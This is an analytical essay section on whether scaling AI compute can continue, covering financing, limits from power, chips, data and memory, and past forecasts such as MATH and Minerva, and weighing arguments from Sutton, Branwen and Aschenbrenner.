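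Lenders committed money before most of this revenue arrived. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was still below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments are to repay the debt, and if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of it. Lenders charged 5.75 per cent interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5 per cent on the unprotected $4.5 billion. Google similarly backed the rent on five data centres, for which developers borrowed another $15.2 billion.

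Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The deals support that conclusion, but only about an eighth of the chip debt is backed solely by Anthropic's credit and the resale value of the chips. For the rest, lenders relied on a guarantee from a supplier that profits from the sale, and a supplier can guarantee only a limited number of its customers.

### Willingness to pay is not a return

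This spending shows that investors and managers expect scaling to pay off, but they could be wrong.

Sceptics usually point to the gap between revenue and investment. *AI Capex Arms Race*, a commentary on the hyperscalers' plans, cites an estimate by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its infrastructure. It puts actual revenue at $50 to $100 billion, and says direct AI revenue covers about 15 per cent of capital spending on AI. But a year's revenue is a harsh measure for equipment that lasts several years, especially when companies are building for customers they don't have yet. The revenue figures are also out of date, since Anthropic alone came close to $50 billion by May.

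Anthropic's finances changed quickly. Epoch AI cites company projections from December 2025, described as optimistic, of a $5.2 billion loss on $4.5 billion of revenue for that year. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was on course to spend about $6 billion on compute, or $24 billion a year, while its annualised revenue in May was $47 billion. Revenue had overtaken compute costs, though the company also had to pay staff and other expenses. However, revenue depends on the whole product, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

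Cloud companies' revenue is rising too. Google Cloud's more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Amazon's cloud sales rose 39 per cent to $46 billion. Part of that comes from AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI renting computing power, so it isn't separate evidence that the final customers will pay enough.

Investors have become less patient. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the hyperscalers' capital spending was growing by about 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow by 23 per cent. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports the projection that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. Spending did overtake cash flow for the four companies in the table, by roughly $26 billion. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion from investors and Meta $95 billion. After the quarterly results, the four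 companies lost about $900 billion of market value in a day, although slower growth in Google's search business also contributed.

### Four physical limits on a training run

Even a company with unlimited funds could be held back by a shortage of inputs. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. The researchers estimated the largest training run that each of four inputs would allow by then. They took account of planned factories and power stations, and assumed that one company could get only part of the supply.

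| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 20 to 600 |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 40 to 4,000 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 200 to 10,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 120 to 400,000 |
| Delays inside the run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 6,000 to 200,000 |

The delays arise because a network's layers must run in order and signals take time to travel between chips. Engineers can process more examples at once, but beyond a certain number, extra examples barely improve each step. Lohn and Musser had thought that traffic between processors might be the main obstacle to larger models, but Epoch AI estimates that it is the most distant of the four obstacles.

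Epoch AI judged a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030, with power likely to run short first and chips second. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute kept growing 4.4 times a year, as it had up to Grok 4, developers would reach that scale around mid-2029.

### Will the text run out?

The best-known forecast about data comes from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. In 2022 they expected language models to run out of high-quality text before 2026. They revised this in 2024, partly because developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough to train on them. Their newer estimate, which Longterm Wiki summarises, is that models will exhaust a stock of about 300 trillion tokens between 2026 and 2032.

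How large a model could that much text support? Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If a developer follows Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, then a dataset of D tokens suits a model with D/20 parameters, and the compute is

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D²

For 300 trillion tokens, this gives about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, about 50 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grows 4.4 times a year, the largest runs would reach that level in early 2028.

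Developers can get more from the stock of text by training on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, but that further repeats soon add little. The estimate of 300 trillion already allows for some repetition, so reusing text doesn't add to it. Epoch AI suggested in a 2024 study that images, video and sound could roughly triple the available data.

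The remaining option is synthetic data, meaning text that models generate for other models to train on. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned in *Nature* of "model collapse". They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained several more in sequence, each on the output of the one before. Unusual material disappeared early, and the later models produced repetitive nonsense, because each model had learned from a slightly distorted copy and added its own distortions.

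Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this result depends on discarding the old data. When they kept the human text and all earlier synthetic text as they added each new batch, the models no longer collapsed. In a simple statistical model that the team could solve exactly, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaced old. When the data accumulated, the error never exceeded about 1.6 times its starting value, because each new batch made up a smaller share of the total.

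The second experiment is closer to what a company would do, since no developer has a reason to delete its human text. It shows that synthetic data need not ruin a model, but not that such data is as useful for training as human writing. Epoch AI described its own hopes for synthetic data as speculation. Generating the text takes compute, so a developer short of data can partly make up for it with more chips, if enough are available.

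### Chips and memory

The forecast that one model would need every AI chip in the world by the end of 2025 assumed tenfold growth, so it no longer applies after the slowdown. By that date the industry had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia processor that analysts use as a unit. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and is now growing by a factor of 2.5 a year.

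Epoch AI assumed in a 2024 study that a developer could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to a single training run by 2030. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold each year from the end of 2025, it would reach the equivalent of nearly 800 million H100s by the end of 2029, and a run of that size would use about an eighth of it. Sustaining that growth would require spending to rise by about two-thirds every year if chips keep improving at their present rate.

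Memory is the tightest part of the supply. An AI processor sits idle unless stored numbers reach it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers beside the processor, is fast enough but difficult to make. It accounts for 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Only three companies make it, and the investment bank Jefferies described their power over prices as unprecedented, according to *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Epoch AI had already identified this memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor as bottlenecks in 2024.

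### Power, and places to use it

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts of power. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But by then chips should do about four times as much work for the same energy, less precise arithmetic should halve the energy needed, and training for three times as long would spread out the demand. Together these would cut the power by a factor of 24. The run would still need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or 6 gigawatts. That is more than the 5 gigawatts serving all the data centres of Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States, at the time of the estimate.

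The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the difficulty is getting enough power to one place in time. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, while recent American power stations of more than 3 gigawatts took around five. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to run, so its owner would pay extra for electricity to avoid leaving the machines idle, but money helps less than usual with this problem.

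Data centres face opposition from other users of the grid. When Amazon arranged to take 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs. Residents also object to data centres over noise, water use and electricity bills. In 2025 the research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects that local opposition had helped to block or delay.

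So far these obstacles have slowed individual projects but have not stopped the trend. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis now holds the record, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects more than twice that at its Hyperion site by January 2028. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts across all its data centres at the end of 2025 and forecasts more than 10 by 2027. If it gets them, it will have enough electricity for the 2030 run three years early, but it would have to stop serving customers to use most of it for training.

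### Which limit binds now

As far as public figures show, no single training run has yet reached any of the four limits. But companies are short of working capacity of any kind, because training competes with customers for the same machines. Even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand in April, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Google says it cannot meet demand for its data centres. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, a sign that supply was short rather than money.

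When computing capacity is late, companies rarely specify whether the delay is due to chips, power or an unfinished building. Epoch AI expected power to be a tighter limit on scaling than chips by 2030. In 2026, memory seems to be at least as serious a constraint.

Money may become the limit again before 2030, for much the same reason Carey gave. OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so for a few years they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they started with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would be using more than 80 per cent of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the total. To quadruple the total every year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually from a base of around $1 trillion.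 Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth.

Financial analysts don't expect anything like it. In the forecasts Vanguard collects, hyperscalers' spending levels off at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If that happens, the computing power added each year will grow only as fast as chips improve, to about 1.5 times the previous year's amount instead of 2.5 times. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, also predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, around when natural text runs out.

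Analysts have recently been badly wrong about AI spending. Their average forecast of AI capital spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web (2026). Even if spending stopped growing, companies would still add over a trillion dollars' worth of data centres and equipment every year, with better chips each time.

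## Did published calculations of a limit come true?

Pesenti never published a calculation for his wall, but two groups of researchers soon published calculations with checkable targets. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, estimated that the next large improvement in image recognition would cost about $100 billion. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, estimated that a language model would need about 10^35 parameters to solve 40 per cent of a set of competition problems. Nobody seems to have reached the image-recognition target, though probably not because compute was too expensive. Google passed the mathematics target about 15 months after the estimate, with a model of 62 billion parameters.

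### Why errors are expensive to remove

Thompson's team searched 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text to find out how much of the progress in these fields had come from compute. Since 2012 researchers had mostly obtained more compute by running more machines for longer. Training AlexNet had taken only two chips, but in 2019 training NoisyStudent, the best image classifier when Thompson's team wrote, took about a thousand of Google's AI chips for six days. The cost of compute obtained this way rises roughly in proportion to the amount, which also worried Pesenti.

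The team argued that deep learning is expensive by design. Suppose a network learns from n examples. Statistical theory suggests that its typical error falls at best in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. The networks in question also have more parameters than examples (NoisyStudent had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million pictures), and to keep that surplus the network has to grow as fast as the data. Four times the examples therefore call for four times the parameters. Training cost depends on the product of the two, so it rises 16-fold. If performance means one divided by the error, then

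compute ≥ constant × performance⁴

The team called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warned that the real relationship might be worse.

A simulation shows why the surplus parameters are useful. The team invented a quantity that depended on 10 out of 1,000 possible factors, and trained several simple models to predict it. A model restricted to the right 10 factors needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while one that had to consider all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularisation, which discourages a model from using unnecessary factors, cut this to 175 observations but saved much less compute than data. The team also tried a model with nine of the right factors and one wrong one, as an expert might have chosen them. It learned quickly and then stopped improving, because no amount of data could replace the missing factor. A large network can overtake the expert's model because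 it considers all the possible factors, which is also why it needs so much compute.

### From 51 models to $100 billion

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a model's error is the share of test pictures for which its first guess doesn't match the label. Few papers reported how much compute they had used, so the team's main estimate for ImageNet rests on 51 models. It measures the work a network does in one pass over a picture, not the work of a whole training run. The fitted line is

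log₁₀(error) = −0.51 − 0.11 × log₁₀(compute)

with compute counted in multiples of AlexNet's. Ten times the compute cuts the error by 22 per cent. Seen the other way round, compute grows with about the ninth power of performance (1 divided by 0.11), so halving the error takes about 500 times the compute. The 95 per cent interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, which means anything from 128 to 15,000 times.

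Compute explained 43 per cent of the variation between models in the logarithm of the error. The rest came from other sources, such as the design of the network or the training data.

The best system at the time had an error of 11.5 per cent. Thompson and colleagues projected that an error of 5 per cent would take 100,000 times more compute and cost about $100 billion. That increase in compute matches their second regression, in which they estimated the compute of whole training runs from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. Its exponent was about 14, and (11.5/5)¹⁴ is about 116,000. The ninth power gives an increase of only about 1,800 times, which would turn a million-dollar experiment into one costing about $2 billion. Whole training runs are the right basis for estimating cost, but the team had this information for only 13 ImageNet models.

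The choice of curve mattered even more than the choice of data. A power law explained 45 per cent of the variation among those 13 models. An exponential curve, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to performance, explained 48 per cent. The team reported the projected cost under both:

| Test and target | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% error (then 11.5%) | $10^11 | $10^19 |
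| ImageNet, 1% error | $10^20 | $10^112 |
| Question answering, 2% error (then 4.6%) | $10^7 | $10^15 |
| English–French translation, 30% error (then 54.4%) | $10^15 | $10^22 |

The two curves fit the existing models about equally well, but their estimates for the first target differ by a factor of 100 million. A third curve, in the paper's supplement, gives a far lower estimate than either. It is a straight line fitted to the 51 models, and it lowers the error by six percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On that line, reaching 5 per cent error would take only about 12 times as much compute. The trend can't continue for long, because a further tenfold increase after that would push the error below zero. But the line explained 36 per cent of the variation, not much less than the 43 per cent for the power law, so the data gave little basis for ruling it out.

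### ImageNet since 2020

The best ImageNet result in Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) is 91.0 per cent accuracy, an error of 9 per cent. The list covers only 22 models and may miss a slightly better one. The leader is CoCa, which Google published in 2022. Codesota's *ImageNet-1K* lists it at 2.1 billion parameters, a little over four times as many as NoisyStudent. Much larger models have cost far less than $100 billion to train, so CoCa can't have cost anywhere near that much. Under the two power laws, cutting the error from 11.5 to 9 per cent should have taken 9 to 31 times the compute, or roughly $10 to $30 million.

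The projection has not failed. No system on the list has reached 5 per cent, and the error has fallen by only about a fifth in more than six years. But nobody has tried paying for the compute to get the rest of the improvement. If the price of compute has fallen as fast as Epoch AI estimates, it is about a tenth of what it was in 2020, and the $100 billion experiment would now cost about $10 billion. If the ninth power applied to whole training runs, the experiment would cost under $200 million, which leading companies already spend on a single language model.

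A second reason for the slow progress is that many ImageNet labels are wrong or incomplete. About a fifth of the pictures show more than one kind of object, but the original test accepts only one answer. When researchers reviewed the remaining mistakes of a few top models by hand, nearly half turned out to be correct. With new labels that allow several answers, the best models were already right about 97 per cent of the time. That doesn't mean they met the 5 per cent error target, because the starting error rate of 11.5 per cent would also have been lower on the easier test.

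The problem affects newer systems too. Earlier studies had found that language models that can also read images were poor at classifying them. Kisel and Volkov (2026) tested such models in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* and attributed much of the poor performance to bad labels and a flawed way of testing. When they showed human annotators the models' answers in difficult cases, the annotators accepted or used about half of them.

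Bad labels set a minimum for the measured error, much as the unpredictable part of a text does in the formula for a language model's loss. A power law without such a minimum gives a price for 1 per cent error even if a perfect classifier would score worse than that. The translation target has the same defect. Its "error" is 100 minus the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. Even a good human translator won't choose exactly the same words as another. The $10^15 in the table may therefore be the estimated cost of a target that no amount of compute can reach.

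### Ten to the thirty-fifth parameters

The limit that Hendrycks and colleagues calculated was easier to test. Their MATH dataset contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, and they kept 5,000 of these for testing. Each problem has one final answer, so a program can mark it. The team also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

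Language models scored between 3.0 and 6.9 per cent. GPT-2 scored 5.4 per cent with 0.1 billion parameters and only 6.9 per cent with 15 times as many, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. If accuracy keeps rising at that rate, getting from 6.9 to 40 per cent takes 26 more tenfold increases, from 1.5 billion parameters to about 10^35.

The team had measured little more than one tenfold increase in model size and extended the line across 26 more. In the same paper, GPT-3, given a few examples but no special training, scored 3.0 per cent with 13 billion parameters and 5.2 per cent with 175 billion. Applying the same method to those scores gives about 10^29 parameters, a million times fewer. That is still far more than anyone could build, so the conclusion that size alone was hopeless didn't depend on which pair of models the team used.

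### What Minerva changed

Google built Minerva from PaLM, its existing family of general language models. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, continued PaLM's training on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Ordinary processing of web pages often garbles formulas, so they wrote software that kept the formulas intact. For the test, they showed the model four problems with worked solutions, then had it write out its own solution without a calculator before giving the final answer.

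They also let the model attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer. There are many ways to get a problem wrong but few ways to get it right, so correct attempts agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. This required more inference compute, with 64 attempts per problem for the largest model and 256 for the others.

| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical training | With voting |
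|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The middle model passed 40 per cent with about 10^24 times fewer parameters than the extrapolation required. But the PaLM results support what Hendrycks and colleagues said about size. The largest PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and still got fewer than one problem in ten right. If the trend from the smallest PaLM to the largest continued, a model would need more than 10^19 parameters to reach 40 per cent.

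Model size mattered much more once the models had been trained on enough mathematics. The extra training added 13 points to the smallest model's score and 25 to the largest's, even though the largest was trained on less than a sixth as much of the new text. A forecast based only on size or only on data would have missed most of this improvement.

A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that GPT-2's accuracy fell from 6.9 to 5.3 per cent when it wrote out a full solution before answering. They suspected that an early mistake threw off the rest of the solution, and they correctly expected the method to become useful once models made fewer mistakes. Extrapolating from weak models was misleading in this case because a technique that hurt them helped stronger ones.

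### What paid forecasters expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, one of MATH's creators, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict progress on four tests, including MATH, with a $5,000 prize pool for each. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7 per cent by the end of June 2022 and just over 50 per cent by 2025. Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3 per cent on 30 June 2022, the date set for the first forecast.

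Minerva's result lay far outside the range that the forecasters had thought likely. Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, did little better. Steinhardt had paid it about $2,500 to forecast the score for 2026, and Minerva reached around the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which Chinchilla had set a record, predicting 57 per cent when the result was about 68. But progress on recognising images altered to fool the model was slower than they expected.

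Steinhardt then made his own forecast for 2023 and did well. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best score that June was 69.6 per cent, slightly below the middle of his range. OpenAI achieved it by training GPT-4 further on mathematics. Steinhardt credited the gain partly to GPT-4's size and longer training, and partly to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, a step OpenAI had meant only as formatting. He admitted forgetting to allow for larger models also learning from more data. In a separate tournament in mid-2022, forecasters chosen for their past accuracy at first gave only a 5 per cent chance that the 2024 score would be above 55 per cent. OpenAI's model passed 55 per cent a year early, and by 2025 the best models solved nearly every problem in the set.

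### How much do better methods save?

An extrapolation from compute or parameters assumes that everything else stays the same or keeps changing as before. Thompson's team tried to separate the effects of compute and better methods by adding each model's year to the regression. The estimated effect of compute did not change, but the share of variation explained rose from 43 to 55 per cent. Three years of better methods improved results as much as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, better methods alone would provide the 100,000-fold reduction in compute in 15 years.

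The team doubted that it would be so simple, because better methods might reduce the compute needed to repeat an old result more than the compute needed to set a new record, and researchers might need more compute to discover those methods. OpenAI's best-known estimate, from 2020, is for repeating an old result. Matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

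Estimates for language models vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Over five years, the compute needed would fall 20-fold at the slow end of that range and 4,000-fold at the fast end. Allowing for better methods therefore does not make an extrapolation much more precise.

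There may be no single rate at which methods become more efficient. In 2025 Hans Gundlach, Thompson and other colleagues examined the estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested individual improvements on small models, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks appears to grow with compute, unlike that of the designs Baidu had tested. If so, a company with a very large computing budget gains much more from the same idea than a university laboratory does, so better methods and more compute are not really alternatives.

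### The authors' defence

Both groups had said that new methods could get past the limit. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay the sums in their table, which they offered as a measure of how much more efficient the field would have to become. They also noted that compute was growing much faster than the fourth power required, which left room for improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that large gains on MATH at a practical cost would need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community".

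This is a good defence against the charge that they had declared the targets impossible, but it also made their forecasts hard to prove wrong, since any success could count as a new method. The evidence on MATH supports them against the narrow claim that scaling alone suffices, but much less against the broad claim that scaling with ordinary improvements does. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the field would need "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs", but Minerva was the same kind of network as PaLM and learned in the same way, by predicting the next token.

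Their own experiments had already shown that better training data could help as much as a 130-fold increase in model size. They had assembled over 100,000 exercises from Khan Academy, a free teaching website, and about five million more generated with mathematical software. A model with 0.1 billion parameters that trained on these exercises before it saw the competition problems scored 5.4 per cent. GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, which had not trained on the exercises, scored 5.2 per cent. Google's researchers went on to collect more mathematical training text.

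## What is the case that scaling current methods suffices?

The case for scaling is an argument from past success. Its supporters stress different parts of it, but it usually runs like this:

1. General methods that can use more and more compute have beaten methods built on human expertise.
2. Neural networks have kept improving through many orders of magnitude of compute, each of them a factor of ten.
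3. As they improved, they gained abilities that critics had thought out of reach.
4. They will gain the missing abilities in the same way.

The history is mostly accurate. The prediction at the end is harder to defend, especially if "scaling suffices" means scaling without better methods.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the historical argument four months before Pesenti's talk. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and described four fields in which methods that relied on computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Most chess researchers tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.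 In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models that used more computation and less human knowledge beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

Sutton's explanation is that compute keeps getting cheaper. The amount available hardly changes during a single research project, so building in human knowledge improves results. Over a slightly longer period, much more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't. He thinks two methods, search and learning, can use any amount of compute.

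Pesenti expected researchers to focus on using their existing compute more efficiently. If Sutton is right, methods designed around scarce compute soon become obsolete. But Sutton was relying on the falling price of compute, whereas the growth in compute that worried Pesenti came largely from companies buying more machines. Prices fall more slowly than budgets can rise, so the bitter lesson doesn't guarantee progress at the pace of the 2010s.

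It also doesn't show that any particular general method is the last one we'll need. Deep learning has since displaced hidden Markov models, the statistical models that won in the 1970s. A speech researcher who decided in 1980 that larger hidden Markov models would be enough would have chosen the wrong model despite having the right principle.

### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, five months after Pesenti's interview with *Wired*. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and much the same design. Until then, engineers had usually given a language model extra training for each new task, but GPT-3 could often do new tasks without it. When a user typed a few examples of a task, the model continued the pattern. It could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve analogies from a college entrance test this way. OpenAI had only trained a much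 larger model to predict text, and hadn't designed it to learn from examples in this way.

In *The scaling hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) argued that this supported a general theory, in which intelligence comes from simple networks and simple learning rules applied to varied experience at a sufficient scale. Under the strong version of the hypothesis, once researchers have a design that scales, they only need to train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. Under a weak version, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, researchers must still invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, though they can then scale up each part.

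GPT-3 did better than he had expected. From earlier models, he had guessed that returns would start to fail at around 100 billion parameters. When they didn't, he concluded that models with trillions of parameters were worth building. He thought they would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million, and Pesenti had just called the top of that range unaffordable. *The Scaling Hypothesis* dismissed FAIR, the laboratory Pesenti oversaw, as "irrelevant and uninterested".

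Branwen also explained why predicting text might lead to intelligence, and his explanation is the best available reply to the objection that the loss shows diminishing returns. He measured a model's error in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. An untrained model starts at 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers the error to about 5 bits, and learning to spell lowers it to between 3 and 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains are tiny. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" does less than 0.02 bits better than one that guesses.

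People score about 0.7 bits, and Branwen estimated that the best models of the time were at least 0.4 bits worse. That gap comes from everything the models still got wrong, such as whether a character in a story is dead or whether ice cream melts in a freezer. To avoid those errors, a model has to keep track of facts and reason about causes. So the last small reductions in loss may be the most valuable, even though they take the most compute.

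This shows that a perfect predictor of human writing would need to understand a great deal, but not that training will produce one. Branwen himself noted that training might need more text than exists or impossibly large models, or might get stuck on surface patterns. He thought GPT-3's results had largely removed these doubts, but they can only do so for models up to that size. He also knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of when the ability to learn from examples would appear, or who could say what a larger model would learn next.

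One of his calculations contains a mistake. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. He expected a thousand times more compute to cut the loss by about another 30 per cent, and asked what that would bring. But he had calculated GPT-2's loss in bits, while GPT-3's came from OpenAI's formula, which uses natural logarithms. On the formula's scale, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had cut it by only about a quarter. The correction helps his case, because a smaller improvement than he thought had produced the new ability. However, the formula sets no lower limit on the loss, so the next fall would probably be smaller than he expected.

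A post on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, drew a different conclusion from the same evidence. It listed falling loss as the first step in the enthusiasts' argument, but predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. It expected them to produce text that sounded more like reasoning, with little practical result. That prediction is hard to reconcile with later models that solve nearly every problem in the MATH dataset, although those models also had kinds of training that GPT-3 did not.

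### Aschenbrenner's count

Leopold Aschenbrenner used the argument to forecast AI progress, calling it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of a 165-page essay. OpenAI had fired him in April 2024, and he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund gave him a financial stake in the forecast.

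He counted orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a result therefore counts as much as doubling the compute.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 times very likely, 1,000 plausible |
| Better algorithms | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times, best guess 100 |
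| Effective compute | 30,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 1 million times, best guess 100,000 |

The best guess of 100,000 requires the higher of his two compute figures, which he called only plausible. That figure looks reasonable so far. Based on the estimates he used for GPT-4, Grok 4 used 12 to 60 times as much compute as GPT-4 about two years later. If growth continued at the rate seen up to Grok 4, the largest training run at the end of 2027 would use roughly 500 to 2,500 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

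Aschenbrenner's third source of progress was "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Training on human ratings had made a small model as popular with users as one over 100 times larger. Asking a model to write out its reasoning could improve its mathematics as much as increasing compute more than tenfold. Models of the time could reason usefully for only a few hundred tokens, he wrote, about as much as a person thinks in a few minutes, but with millions of tokens they could do the equivalent of months of work. He guessed that a little reinforcement learning might be enough to teach them to plan and correct their own mistakes.

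Aschenbrenner's evidence for unhobbling counts against the narrow claim that larger pre-training runs are enough. On METR's tasks for AI agents, GPT-4's score rose from 5 per cent to nearly 40 per cent through further training, tools and software built around the model. The underlying model stayed the same, so none of that gain came from a larger pre-training run. Aschenbrenner also wrote that developers were running out of internet text, and that without new methods "we'd plateau" however much they invested.

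The weakest part of the forecast is its scale of ability. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school pupil, and reasoned that an equal increase in effective compute would produce an equal jump, to the level of a researcher. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, but the forecast depends on it because effective compute measures the inputs to a model rather than its abilities. It does not show that the gap between a pupil and a researcher is the same size as the gap between a preschooler and a pupil. A model that passes a pupil's exams may also still lack abilities that every pupil has.

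### From past progress to the missing abilities

Aschenbrenner says the trend in the loss has held over more than 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is strong evidence about the loss. He says performance on tests almost always follows a consistent trend too, and that "it's usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". This evidence is weaker, because if a researcher chooses the graph after seeing the results, a straight line shows that the results are orderly, but not that anyone could have predicted them.

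Pessimists' failed predictions are easier to check. In January 2023, just after GPT-3.5 got a D on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A before 2029. GPT-4 got an A about two months later. Aschenbrenner gives several more examples, but he was collecting only critics' mistakes, so his list can't show how often abilities that optimists predicted failed to arrive.

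It also matters why a model gained an ability. Aschenbrenner treats the rapid progress on MATH as a defeat for the sceptics, but increasing PaLM's size alone had done little to improve its results on that test. Successes like Minerva's show that researchers are good at overcoming obstacles, but not that scale alone would overcome them.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has drawn a similar conclusion from the pace of progress. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) quotes his remark that if you "eyeball the rate" at which capabilities are increasing, it looks as if "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". Aschenbrenner quotes him as saying of the shortage of text, "My guess is that this will not be a blocker", because there are many ways round it. Another essay, *Will scaling work*, put the shortage at five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, which is too large for ordinary gains in efficiency to close.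 Developers would need a source of training other than human writing to close it, so Amodei's confidence about data depends on new methods working.

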